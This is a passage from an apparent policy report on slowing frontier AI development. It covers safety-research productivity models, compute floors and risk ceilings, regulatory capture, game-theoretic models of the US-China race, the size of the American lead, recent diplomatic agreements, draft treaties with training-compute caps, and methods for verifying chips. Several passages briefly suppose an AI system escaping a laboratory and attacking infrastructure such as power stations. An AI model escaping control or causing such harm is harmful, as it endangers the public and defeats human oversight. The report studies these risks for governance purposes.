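4. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30.
5. Since 17.2 is 57% of 30, safety research must be at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is less productive, no rule can keep both promises.

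A company can't use all its compute for safety research for the entire period, because it also has to develop the models. Gan tests a plan in which the company does only safety research for 12 months. Compute grows fourfold in that time, so the company can then follow its original development path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and use the rest for more safety research. Under this plan, the company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work.

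At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years, but they receive nothing for the first 30 months. The loss is only 13% because services grow so quickly that five years of them are worth almost 14 times as much as the first two. The model assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, although a company with no paying customers for two and a half years would struggle to buy chips.

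Better evidence about how productive safety research is would reduce what customers lose under the promises. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed value, 7.5 months of initial safety research would be enough. Customers would then lose only 4.1% of five-year services, and the risk would again be 8%.

These numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from measurements. The 18 months, the 75% risk, the three companies and the 12-month deadline all come from its example. Gan also chose the productivity of safety research to match the project's guess that a good risk ceiling would lower the risk to 40%.

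Gan repeats the calculation for full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, but lowers the ceiling in proportion, so the required productivity stays the same. If a regulator kept the original ceiling and the full-speed risk were 5%, the danger of running the final model would be only about twice the ceiling, and the minimum productivity would fall from 57% to about 11%.

The plan also assumes that safety research on early models still protects people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless along the way, the plan would fail even at the assumed productivity. A monthly ceiling on the hazard also allows a high total risk. A hazard at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe. The plan does much better only because its hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator who cares about the total risk should consider limiting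 it directly.

### When slowing down backfires

A risk ceiling fixes the hazard, so the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays AI by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. With compute floors and the rule on older models, the risk varies instead, because the delay is fixed.

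If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk, because people spend longer with each dangerous model. In that case, compute floors raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and the rule on older models raises it by 16.8. The rule on older models increases the risk more because it slows development most near the end, when models are most dangerous to run.

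Gan also compares the rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works, adjusting each rule to cause about a year of delay.

| Rule | Largest fall in the probability of catastrophe | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 71 points | Falls by 15 points |
| Early pause, with research compute moved to safety | 68 points | Falls by 21 points |
| Risk ceiling | 74 points | Rises by 24 points |
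| Older models for AI research | 36 points | Rises by 12 points |

The risk ceiling has both the best and the worst result. A government that doesn't know how well safety research works therefore has a reason to prefer compute floors or an early pause, even if it agrees with the AI Futures Project that a perfect ceiling would be better.

The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, when more capable AI can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause works best if it starts immediately, which lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. Starting later works better if safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve and half of the early knowledge fades. In that case, starting after about nine months lowers the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for starting immediately. So even if the AI Futures Project is right, pausing early is only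 slightly worse in this case, whereas in the main scenario a pause that starts after about month 17 increases the risk.

Gan's scenario also suggests that a short wait before using new models for research would achieve little. To delay development by 12 months, companies would have to use models that are 21 months old for research. A 14-day wait would mainly serve as practice, and a 90-day wait would still be modest.

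### Who gives up compute for safety

If the government requires more safety research, the compute for it has to be taken from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research, for a company that starts with 45% of its compute going to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety.

Taking compute from customers reduces the services they get now but doesn't delay any model, so no rival gains ground. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models. That wait is a greater loss if customers can use the research chips once development is finished, in which case taking the compute from customers does less harm. If the chips are poorly suited to serving customers, capability research should give up some compute too.

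In one comparison, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during development, and the company uses much of the extra safety compute early so that what it learns about safety protects people for longer. This lowers a 75% probability of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% probability to 14%. The best tested rule that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

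This result may not apply to real companies. Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. With that share, under the model, it is better to take compute from capability research, even if customers could later use every chip.

### Compliance costs and regulatory capture

Rules often burden small companies more than large ones, because some costs don't depend on size. A $20 million audit would take 0.04% of the annual revenue of a company that brings in $50 billion, but 4% for one that brings in $500 million. Expensive rules could leave the market to a few large developers.

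The usual reply is that frontier rules apply only to large developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted five to ten US companies that build frontier models, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. An audit would add little to that cost. The revenue thresholds in the state laws are also meant to spare small developers, but according to Lawfare, startups say the thresholds don't fully do so. For example, large developers could pass requirements on to startups that use their models. Revenue thresholds can also miss dangerous models, since a well-funded company with no product could build a frontier model while earning almost nothing.

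Winter and Bullock argue that governments can reduce some risks without meaningfully affecting innovation. They say governments should build up their ability to regulate while avoiding heavy rules in the short term. A pause or a nine-month restriction on research models would clearly not fit this approach.

*Regulatory capture* happens when companies shape the rules meant to control them to serve their own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei set the pace because his company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. A uniform delay could help keep it in front. Karpf accepts that regulation can change the incentives driving the race, but he objects to who writes the rules.

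Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. He has also warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* similarly says that no single company or interest group should decide the pace of AI.

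A company gives up nothing by making statements like these. Anthropic's delays are better evidence of sincerity, since it lost time and probably revenue, but a sincere company can still propose rules that happen to suit it. Karpf notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably to Amodei's plan. They would have little reason to welcome a rule that helped only Anthropic, but all three companies could benefit from one that kept newcomers out.

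The danger is greatest if the companies agree on a speed limit among themselves. Competition law restricts such agreements because competitors can use them to limit supply and raise prices. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. If the government writes the limit, it can consult smaller companies and customers first, though large developers will still lobby it.

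Companies can also influence a rule after it becomes law. The AI Futures Project expects developers to press risk assessors to call their models safe. Another advantage of compute floors is that catching a company that misreports its chip use is easier than proving that an assessor was too generous. The group suggests starting with a safety floor of about 5% of compute, low enough to do little damage even if a company spent all of that compute on making its models more capable.

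## Deciding whether one country's rules are enough

If a country with no frontier developers banned frontier AI tomorrow, its people would be little safer, because a system that escaped from a laboratory abroad could still reach them. The United States could do much more alone, since its companies build most of the leading models. But even an American rule might fail if developers moved abroad or a rival caught up, and Americans might not want to pay for safety that mostly benefits foreigners.

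If developers respond to a country's rule by moving abroad, the rule's effect depends on how much work they move and how dangerous that work becomes. If a rule stops some risky work, but half of it restarts in another country where it is twice as dangerous, the rule doesn't reduce the total risk. A small country should expect much of the work to leave, because developers can rent computing power elsewhere. The United States should expect less to leave, because it has most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, and a company that left would struggle to find enough chips. Congress could also write a rule that covers American companies' work abroad. Foreign developers are the bigger problem, because they don't have to move to escape an American rule.

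The country that adopts a rule pays for it, while everyone shares the benefit. At $10 million per life, lowering the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is worth about $340 billion if only American lives count, but about $8 trillion if every life worldwide counts equally. A rule that achieved this and cost the United States $1 trillion would fail an American cost-benefit test but easily pass a global one. Every other country would benefit without paying, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to act.

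### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem

People who think an agreement is impossible often describe the AI race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by building advanced AI whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither built it. In a *coordination problem*, each side would rather hold back, but only if it is confident that the other will too.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay, shows that whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI. Two rivals each choose whether to pause or to build superintelligence. If neither builds, nothing changes. If both build, they are equally likely to win. A winner that keeps control gains W, and the loser loses W. With probability q, the winner loses control and each side loses D.

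In the tables below, W is 10 and D is 90. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

If q is 5%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

If q is 20%, it is a coordination problem:

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A builds** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

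In the first table, A should build whatever B does. In the second, A should build only if it expects B to. Building against a rival that pauses is worthwhile only if (1 − q) · W exceeds q · D, so the race becomes a coordination problem when q is above

W / (W + D)

This is 10% in the example. At the AI researchers' median of 5%, losing control would have to be more than 19 times as bad as winning is good.

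Above the crossover, each side still needs some confidence that the other will pause. A should pause if it thinks the probability that B will pause is greater than (1 − q) · W / (q · D). This threshold is 90% if q is 11%, 44% if q is 20%, and 11% if q is 50%. The more likely each side thinks it is that winning would be fatal, the less trust an agreement needs. If both were certain of it, neither would gain anything by building, even if the other paused.

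Both sides have to see the danger, though. If A puts q at 20% and B puts it at 5%, B will build regardless of what A does. A will expect this and build too.

The essay assumes that a second competitor doesn't make the race more dangerous. If competing made both sides careless and raised q from 20% to 30%, A would get −27 by joining the race and −26 by staying out. A should then pause even if B doesn't. A government that expects a race to go badly enough therefore has a selfish reason to stay out.

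### How competition affects safety

The danger is fixed in the payoff tables, but developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is s, the probability of disaster is 1 − s.

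The teams also have a level of enmity toward each other, from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The table applies the model's formulas to a case in which ability and safety affect the race equally.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know nobody's ability | If they know only their own | If they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
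| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. Risk also rises when teams know one another's ability, because teams cut corners when they know they are behind or that a rival is close. If everyone's ability is public, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so doubling the lead raises safety as much as halving the enmity.

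These percentages are too high to take literally, because teams in the model can't stop, and in a disaster they lose no more than the prize they hoped to win. The model therefore leaves out the fear of disaster that could turn the race into a coordination problem.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, the firms favor speed more, which raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well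 try to win.

In their model, a firm that credibly commits to going slower can lead its competitors to slow down too, which suggests that a binding law in one country might do more than move the work to others. Limiting resources such as chips, however, can backfire when there are few competitors, because firms with more resources may put some of them toward safety. But the model is about firms, and a foreign government might respond to another country's restraint by speeding up.

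### When rivals can respond to each other

In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a share of the fastest possible development. If either firm's AI gets ahead of it, a hazard arises that could end both firms' profits for good. Progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. If the hazard is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

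- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and lasting restraint is impossible.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace with safety is stable and a permanent race is not.

If α is 20% a year, β is 10%, and safety advances half as fast as AI could, the cutoffs are hazards of 5% and 10% a year. A total risk of 5% spread over three years is about 1.7% a year, which is below both cutoffs, so the firms would race. If safety advanced 90% as fast as AI could, the cutoffs would fall to 1% and 2%, and the firms could show restraint at the same hazard. Funding safety research may therefore make AI safer and a deal easier to keep.

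The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about harm to the rest of society, as a government should. They think the model might apply to the United States and China.

Restraint is harder to sustain when a rival can hide its newest models, because it can build up a lead before anyone responds. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 12%, the model's formula implies that restraint can survive a delay in detection of up to about 17 months when the hazard is 5.5% a year, and up to about six and a half years when it is 7%. The exact delays mean little because the profit rates are invented, but rivals who see only a moderate danger would need to detect cheating much faster than rivals who see a severe one.

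In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine a race between two firms in which stopping is permanent and the danger comes only from further development. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, both stop by the time the danger outweighs the extra profit. If each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, both may race until a disaster happens.

They then add the possibility that a rival would never stop. In one numerical example, the hazard is 100% a year, which means about a 63% chance of disaster in the first year, and a firm takes two years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. If each firm thinks the chance that its rival is willing to stop is below about 9%, both always race to disaster. Above about 17%, stopping becomes much more likely. At 50%, two firms that are both willing to stop will race forever at most 4% of the time.

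Better information can sometimes hurt in this model too, because firms that can quickly learn whether a rival has stopped are each tempted to wait for proof before stopping themselves. Even so, Fudenberg and Koh give a government more reason to favor openness than Armstrong and colleagues do. Governments negotiating over AI can respond to what they learn about a rival's compliance, unlike the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, which choose their precautions once. That information is therefore probably more useful to governments than the older model suggests.

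*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each either pause or race to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause out of self-interest if losing control would do enough harm, and both race if it would do little, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, they may need to trust each other in order to pause, or the leader may pause while the country behind races to overtake it. In the last case, pausing is rational for the leader but doesn't remove the danger. The 15% is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers, and is well above their median estimate.

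*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that a greater shared danger makes countries more willing to race. The payoff tables show why the danger may not deter either country. If country B is certain to build, country A faces the same probability of catastrophe whether or not it builds, so only the prize affects its choice. The danger deters A only if A thinks holding back would reduce the danger, either by persuading B to stop or by making the race less reckless.

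### How much time a lead buys

A country that is ahead can slow down for a while without losing its lead. American models are ahead of Chinese ones, but estimates of the lead range from a few months to over two years because they measure different things.

Epoch AI, a research group, compared the performance of released models and found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. These figures measure past performance, and the newest models compared date from December 2025. They are also weak evidence about stronger models that companies have not released.

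User ratings make the lead look smaller. Fortune (2026) reported on a Stanford study that used Arena scores, which come from people choosing between two models' answers. The best American model was more than 300 points ahead in May 2023 but only 39 in March 2026. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means people prefer the American model about 56% of the time. But people may not notice differences in the abilities that matter most for catastrophic risk, such as doing AI research.

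The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's November 2026 article *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* puts that at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger's computers use 170 megawatts, about 18% of what Colossus 2 uses, so the gap reflects less efficient chips as well as a smaller site. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest data center in August 2024 had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, which puts Horinger 27 months behind by this measure.

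China will probably not close the chip gap soon. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times Huawei's supply of the specialized memory that AI chips need, and will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Nvidia's total computing output would then be about 100 times Huawei's.

China can be closer to the United States in AI models than in data centers. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expected China to be only three to six months behind even if the United States had five times as much computing power. One reason is that American companies divide their chips among many projects, while China could combine its chips in one. Another is that China can copy American technology. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China would use smuggled chips and stolen technology to stay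 one to two years behind while it builds up its own chip industry.

These estimates are of different kinds, so averaging them would make little sense. Epoch AI's seven months describes the past, its 7% describes the capacity of two sites, and the AI Futures Project's three to six months is a forecast that depends on what China does. A government deciding how long it can slow down needs a fourth figure, the time a rival would take to catch up after the leader slows.

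A rival that is seven months behind and keeps its pace will catch up in seven months if the leader stops, or in 14 months if the leader slows to half speed. A rival that mostly copies the leader would take longer, because it would soon have less to copy. But it could catch up almost immediately if it stole the leader's best model.

The United States can therefore adopt some rules without waiting for China. Audits and incident reports barely slow development, and even Amodei's proposed wait of up to 90 days before using new models for research is shorter than most estimates of the US lead. A one-year pause would erase a seven-month lead unless China also slowed down, and a pause of several years would almost certainly require an agreement. A country without a lead can do even less alone, because rules for its own developers don't restrict the more advanced models built elsewhere.

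Some people conclude that the United States should lengthen its lead first. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead lets the winner be more careful, but if the measures that doubled the lead also doubled the enmity, the two effects would cancel out. A lead also improves safety only if the leader uses the time to be careful, and companies in the leading country may still be racing each other.

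### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would discuss the technology's risks and benefits and next meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on communication during military crises, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

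The two countries agreed to talk, but the announced terms don't limit what either may build or how fast. They also require each side to report incidents, though Berkowitz notes that the announcement didn't specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. If an American model escaped, for example, officials would still have to decide whether to call Beijing and how much to reveal.

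The channel could still reduce one serious danger. If an escaped AI system attacked Chinese power stations from American servers, China might mistake it for a deliberate American attack. A quick call could help prevent retaliation, and neither country would have to slow down. The channel would do much less to stop the system from escaping.

Talks may also change what each side believes about the other, which is important in a coordination problem. Xi said at the summit that AI must always remain "under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump had said earlier that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Neither remark is strong evidence of what a government would do, since a leader who planned to race could also praise human control. A sacrifice the other side could observe, such as delaying a major training run, would be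 more convincing.

### Whether rivalry rules out a deal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who cowrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, argued in 2024 that an AI arms control agreement would be extremely unstable in a close race, because a country could break out of it too easily and a rival that fell months behind might never catch up. The commentator Hunter Ash adds that nuclear deterrence doesn't carry over to AI, because a country can keep nuclear weapons in reserve and retaliate if attacked, but might have no time to build a superintelligence after its rival has launched one. Ash thinks deterrence could work only if the probability of catastrophe were well over 50%.

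*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes both Ash and Aschenbrenner, and it answers Ash more successfully. In its model, the crossover exceeds 50% only if losing control is less bad than winning is good. Few people who take extinction seriously would accept that, although a leader who expected defeat to mean permanent subjugation might come closer. Aschenbrenner's worry about cheating remains even if both sides would prefer to pause, because each would need to know that the other was complying, as the essay acknowledges. Fudenberg and Koh's results show how secrecy can undo restraint that both sides want.

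Analysts of US-China relations tend to expect modest progress. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together." Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control fits AGI poorly and suggests new arrangements that would separate military from civilian uses.

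The models suggest that an agreement becomes possible, even between rivals, when both governments think losing control of AI is likely and terrible enough, and can find out soon enough whether the other is cheating. They don't support the claim that shared danger makes a deal likely. Negotiators can do little by themselves to change how dangerous AI is, but they can exchange evidence about the danger and prepare ways to check compliance. IFP, the think tank behind the 23 low-regret recommendations, wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to do both. That preparation would be useful even if the two governments don't yet agree that they need a limit.

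## Writing a binding agreement that can be verified

When President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). They would have to define a "major" decision, and each would need a way to check on the other. A treaty that limited AI development would also need a limit that both sides can measure, a right to inspect, and clauses on who joins, what follows a breach and how a member leaves.

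Campaigners and researchers have drafted several binding agreements on AI. Miotti (2023) wrote an early one in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is longer and accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters call many of its numbers guesses. The table compares both drafts with the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997.

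| Clause | Miotti, 2023 | If Anyone Builds It, 2025 | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | AI systems above 10^24 operations, and human-level AI of any size | Superintelligence, training above 10^24 operations, further training of existing models above 10^23, and some research | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons |
| What it allows under supervision | Systems above 10^21 operations | Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Some dangerous chemicals for peaceful uses |
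| Changing the limits | Conference at least once a year | The agency's head can act at once, for 30 days; after that a council majority must agree | Simplified procedure for the lists of chemicals |
| Checking | States report their own hardware and negotiate the rest later | Chip register, constant monitoring, surprise inspections | Declarations, routine and surprise inspections |
| After a breach | Report to the UN Security Council, negotiation | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes | Loss of privileges, collective measures, referral to the UN |
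| Leaving | Allowed | 12 months' notice, and the state must first give up its large chip clusters | 90 days' notice |
| Benefits | Talks on sharing them | Exemptions for uses such as medicine, and help with safe AI | Trade and cooperation in peaceful chemistry |

Miotti's draft sets a hard limit but leaves inspections and the agency that would run them to later negotiations. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft fills in those parts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has published a similar agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the plan would be technically sufficient if states carried it out today, but new ways of developing AI could weaken it and the political will does not yet exist.

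Other proposals would require less. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense journal, considers a US-China agreement under which each side would declare its large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty whose limits apply only after a trigger. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries, and their series continues in Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026). In the payoff tables above, mutual restraint is rational only if both governments think the danger is high enough and each expects the other to comply.

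### Why the drafts limit training compute

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, but a developer can calculate its training compute in advance. For a language model, the number of operations is roughly

6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 2.4 trillion tokens uses about 10^24 operations, which is the cap in both drafts. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, so both drafts would forbid training another model on that scale.

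Compute is also useful for enforcement. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that governments can detect large data centers, measure their computing power and withhold chips from a violator.

Better algorithms weaken a compute cap. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that rate has continued, training with 10^24 operations, the cap in the draft Miotti published three years ago, now achieves what took about 2.3 × 10^25 operations then. That is slightly more than GPT-4 used. To hold models to the level the cap allowed in 2023, it would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 today and 2 × 10^21 three years from now.

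If the cap kept falling, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The largest cluster that the *If Anyone Builds It* draft leaves unmonitored has the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, this cluster would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, but only a day and a half to perform 2 × 10^21. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) therefore also proposes restricting some research on algorithms and hardware, so that the cap stays effective for longer.

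Developers also use compute to improve models after the initial training. Since late 2024, much progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training rewards its successes, and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft counts reinforcement learning toward its lower cap of 10^23 operations. It sets no cap on the compute a finished model uses to answer, because answering doesn't change the model's parameters.

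This gap matters more now than when the treaty was drafted. Companies could keep running huge numbers of copies of 2026's frontier models unless a model met the draft's definition of superintelligence, an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If existing models are already dangerous to run, a cap on training new ones doesn't remove that danger.

Definitions can leave loopholes too. Miotti's draft counts 32-bit operations, but developers now do most training with 16-bit or smaller numbers, so a company's lawyers could argue that hardly any of it counts. The 2025 draft counts either all operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* predicts that developers will look for creative ways of counting if strict rules depend on compute, and that a threshold based only on compute probably won't be enough in the long run. A threshold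 is more useful for deciding which projects to inspect than for deciding which models are safe.

### Who has to join, and what they get

An agreement between the United States and China would at first cover most frontier AI development. The two countries would also need the cooperation of the countries that supply the chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips.

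Controlling this supply chain is the main answer to the objection that some states won't sign. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and all three built nuclear weapons. One outsider with a superintelligence could be enough for a catastrophe, so the *If Anyone Builds It* draft would by default deny non-members AI chips and the equipment to make them. Members would also need permission to sell non-members other advanced chips, which the draft defines broadly enough to include many phone and car chips.

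That threat would be strong against a country with few chips of its own, but members would lose sales, and some outsiders would respond by building their own chip industries. It would also have little effect on a country that had stockpiled chips before the treaty began.

An agreement could offer members chips as well as threaten to withhold them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes limiting access to advanced chips to countries whose national rules an international agency has certified. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) proposes offering China equal access in exchange for mutual pacing.

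The objection about lost benefits is harder to answer. An article in Lawfare calls AI disarmament "a nonstarter" because countries would miss out on new medicines, technologies and wealth. The drafts would let people keep the AI they already have. MIRI's agreement preserves access to current applications, and the *If Anyone Builds It* draft lets two-thirds of the agency's council approve exemptions for activities such as medical technology and driverless cars. But the discoveries described in the Lawfare article would come largely from models that don't exist yet, so a long ban would mean giving them up.

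Sharing the benefits of AI would be cheap. The NPT promises its members help with peaceful nuclear technology, which requires expensive reactors and fuel. Lawfare notes that a country that develops a better AI model can give others access at almost no cost beyond the compute to run it. The country could keep control of the model by running it on its own servers.

According to a paper from the Hoover Institution, demand for AI's beneficial uses is likely to make restrictions hard to sustain politically. That is a reason to state from the start what evidence would end the restrictions.

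### What weapons inspectors found and missed

Inspectors have a good record of checking what states declare. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 metric tons, under international supervision.

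Inspectors have had more trouble finding what states hide. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research center without discovering a secret weapons program, part of which was in other buildings at the same site. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, but international investigators concluded that it used sarin again in 2017.

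Sometimes inspectors find the problem but governments fail to solve it. In 1992 the IAEA found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused to let inspectors see more, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Treaties have fared worse without inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons program after joining it. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, before Russia tested the missile that the United States cited as its reason for withdrawing in 2019.

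What states agree to ban has also depended on what they can check. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the negotiations over a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests. An AI treaty might similarly start with large training runs and leave out research that nobody can monitor well.

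AI differs from these weapons in several ways that affect inspection:

- **The same chips do permitted and forbidden work.** Counting warheads shows whether a country has too many. Counting chips doesn't show whether they are answering customers or training a new model.
- **A violation can be very quick.** IAEA inspectors aim to detect the diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. China's Horinger data center could perform 10^24 operations in under nine hours, assuming that its chips run at 40% of full speed.
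- **A finished model is easy to copy.** Inspectors can lock up plutonium, but a violator could send a model abroad before they arrived.
- **Private companies own most of the equipment.** They have trade secrets and customers' data to protect.

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) adds that more countries are gaining the resources needed for advanced AI, and that inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which states and companies would refuse. The supply of advanced chips is still highly concentrated, though, so the first point is weaker for frontier models than for older ones. The second is a strong objection to inspecting the content of models, which is why the drafts focus on chips.

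### How inspectors could check AI chips

The *If Anyone Builds It* draft gives each member 120 days to register its larger clusters and move them into declared sites. The register would list each chip's location, type and, where available, serial number. Members would update it every 90 days and announce chip transfers 14 days ahead. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and members would need supervision to scrap broken ones.

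Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, find that states could verify many kinds of agreement, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment. The main methods are at different stages:

| Method | Is it ready? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
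| Registering chips and tracking sales | Mostly, for new chips | Chips that countries bought earlier or smuggled |
| Satellite images and power use | Yes, for large sites | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Yes | What the chips are computing |
| Switching chips off | Yes | Chips at undeclared sites |
| Limiting the connections between chips | Partly; it needs testing against skilled cheats | Training methods that need little communication |
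| Rerunning samples of declared work | It needs research, especially on protecting secrets | Work that the operator didn't declare |
| Monitoring devices in the chips | They need research and secure hardware | Chips without the device, or with a disabled one |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes, but nobody has tested them for AI | Projects whose staff stay silent |

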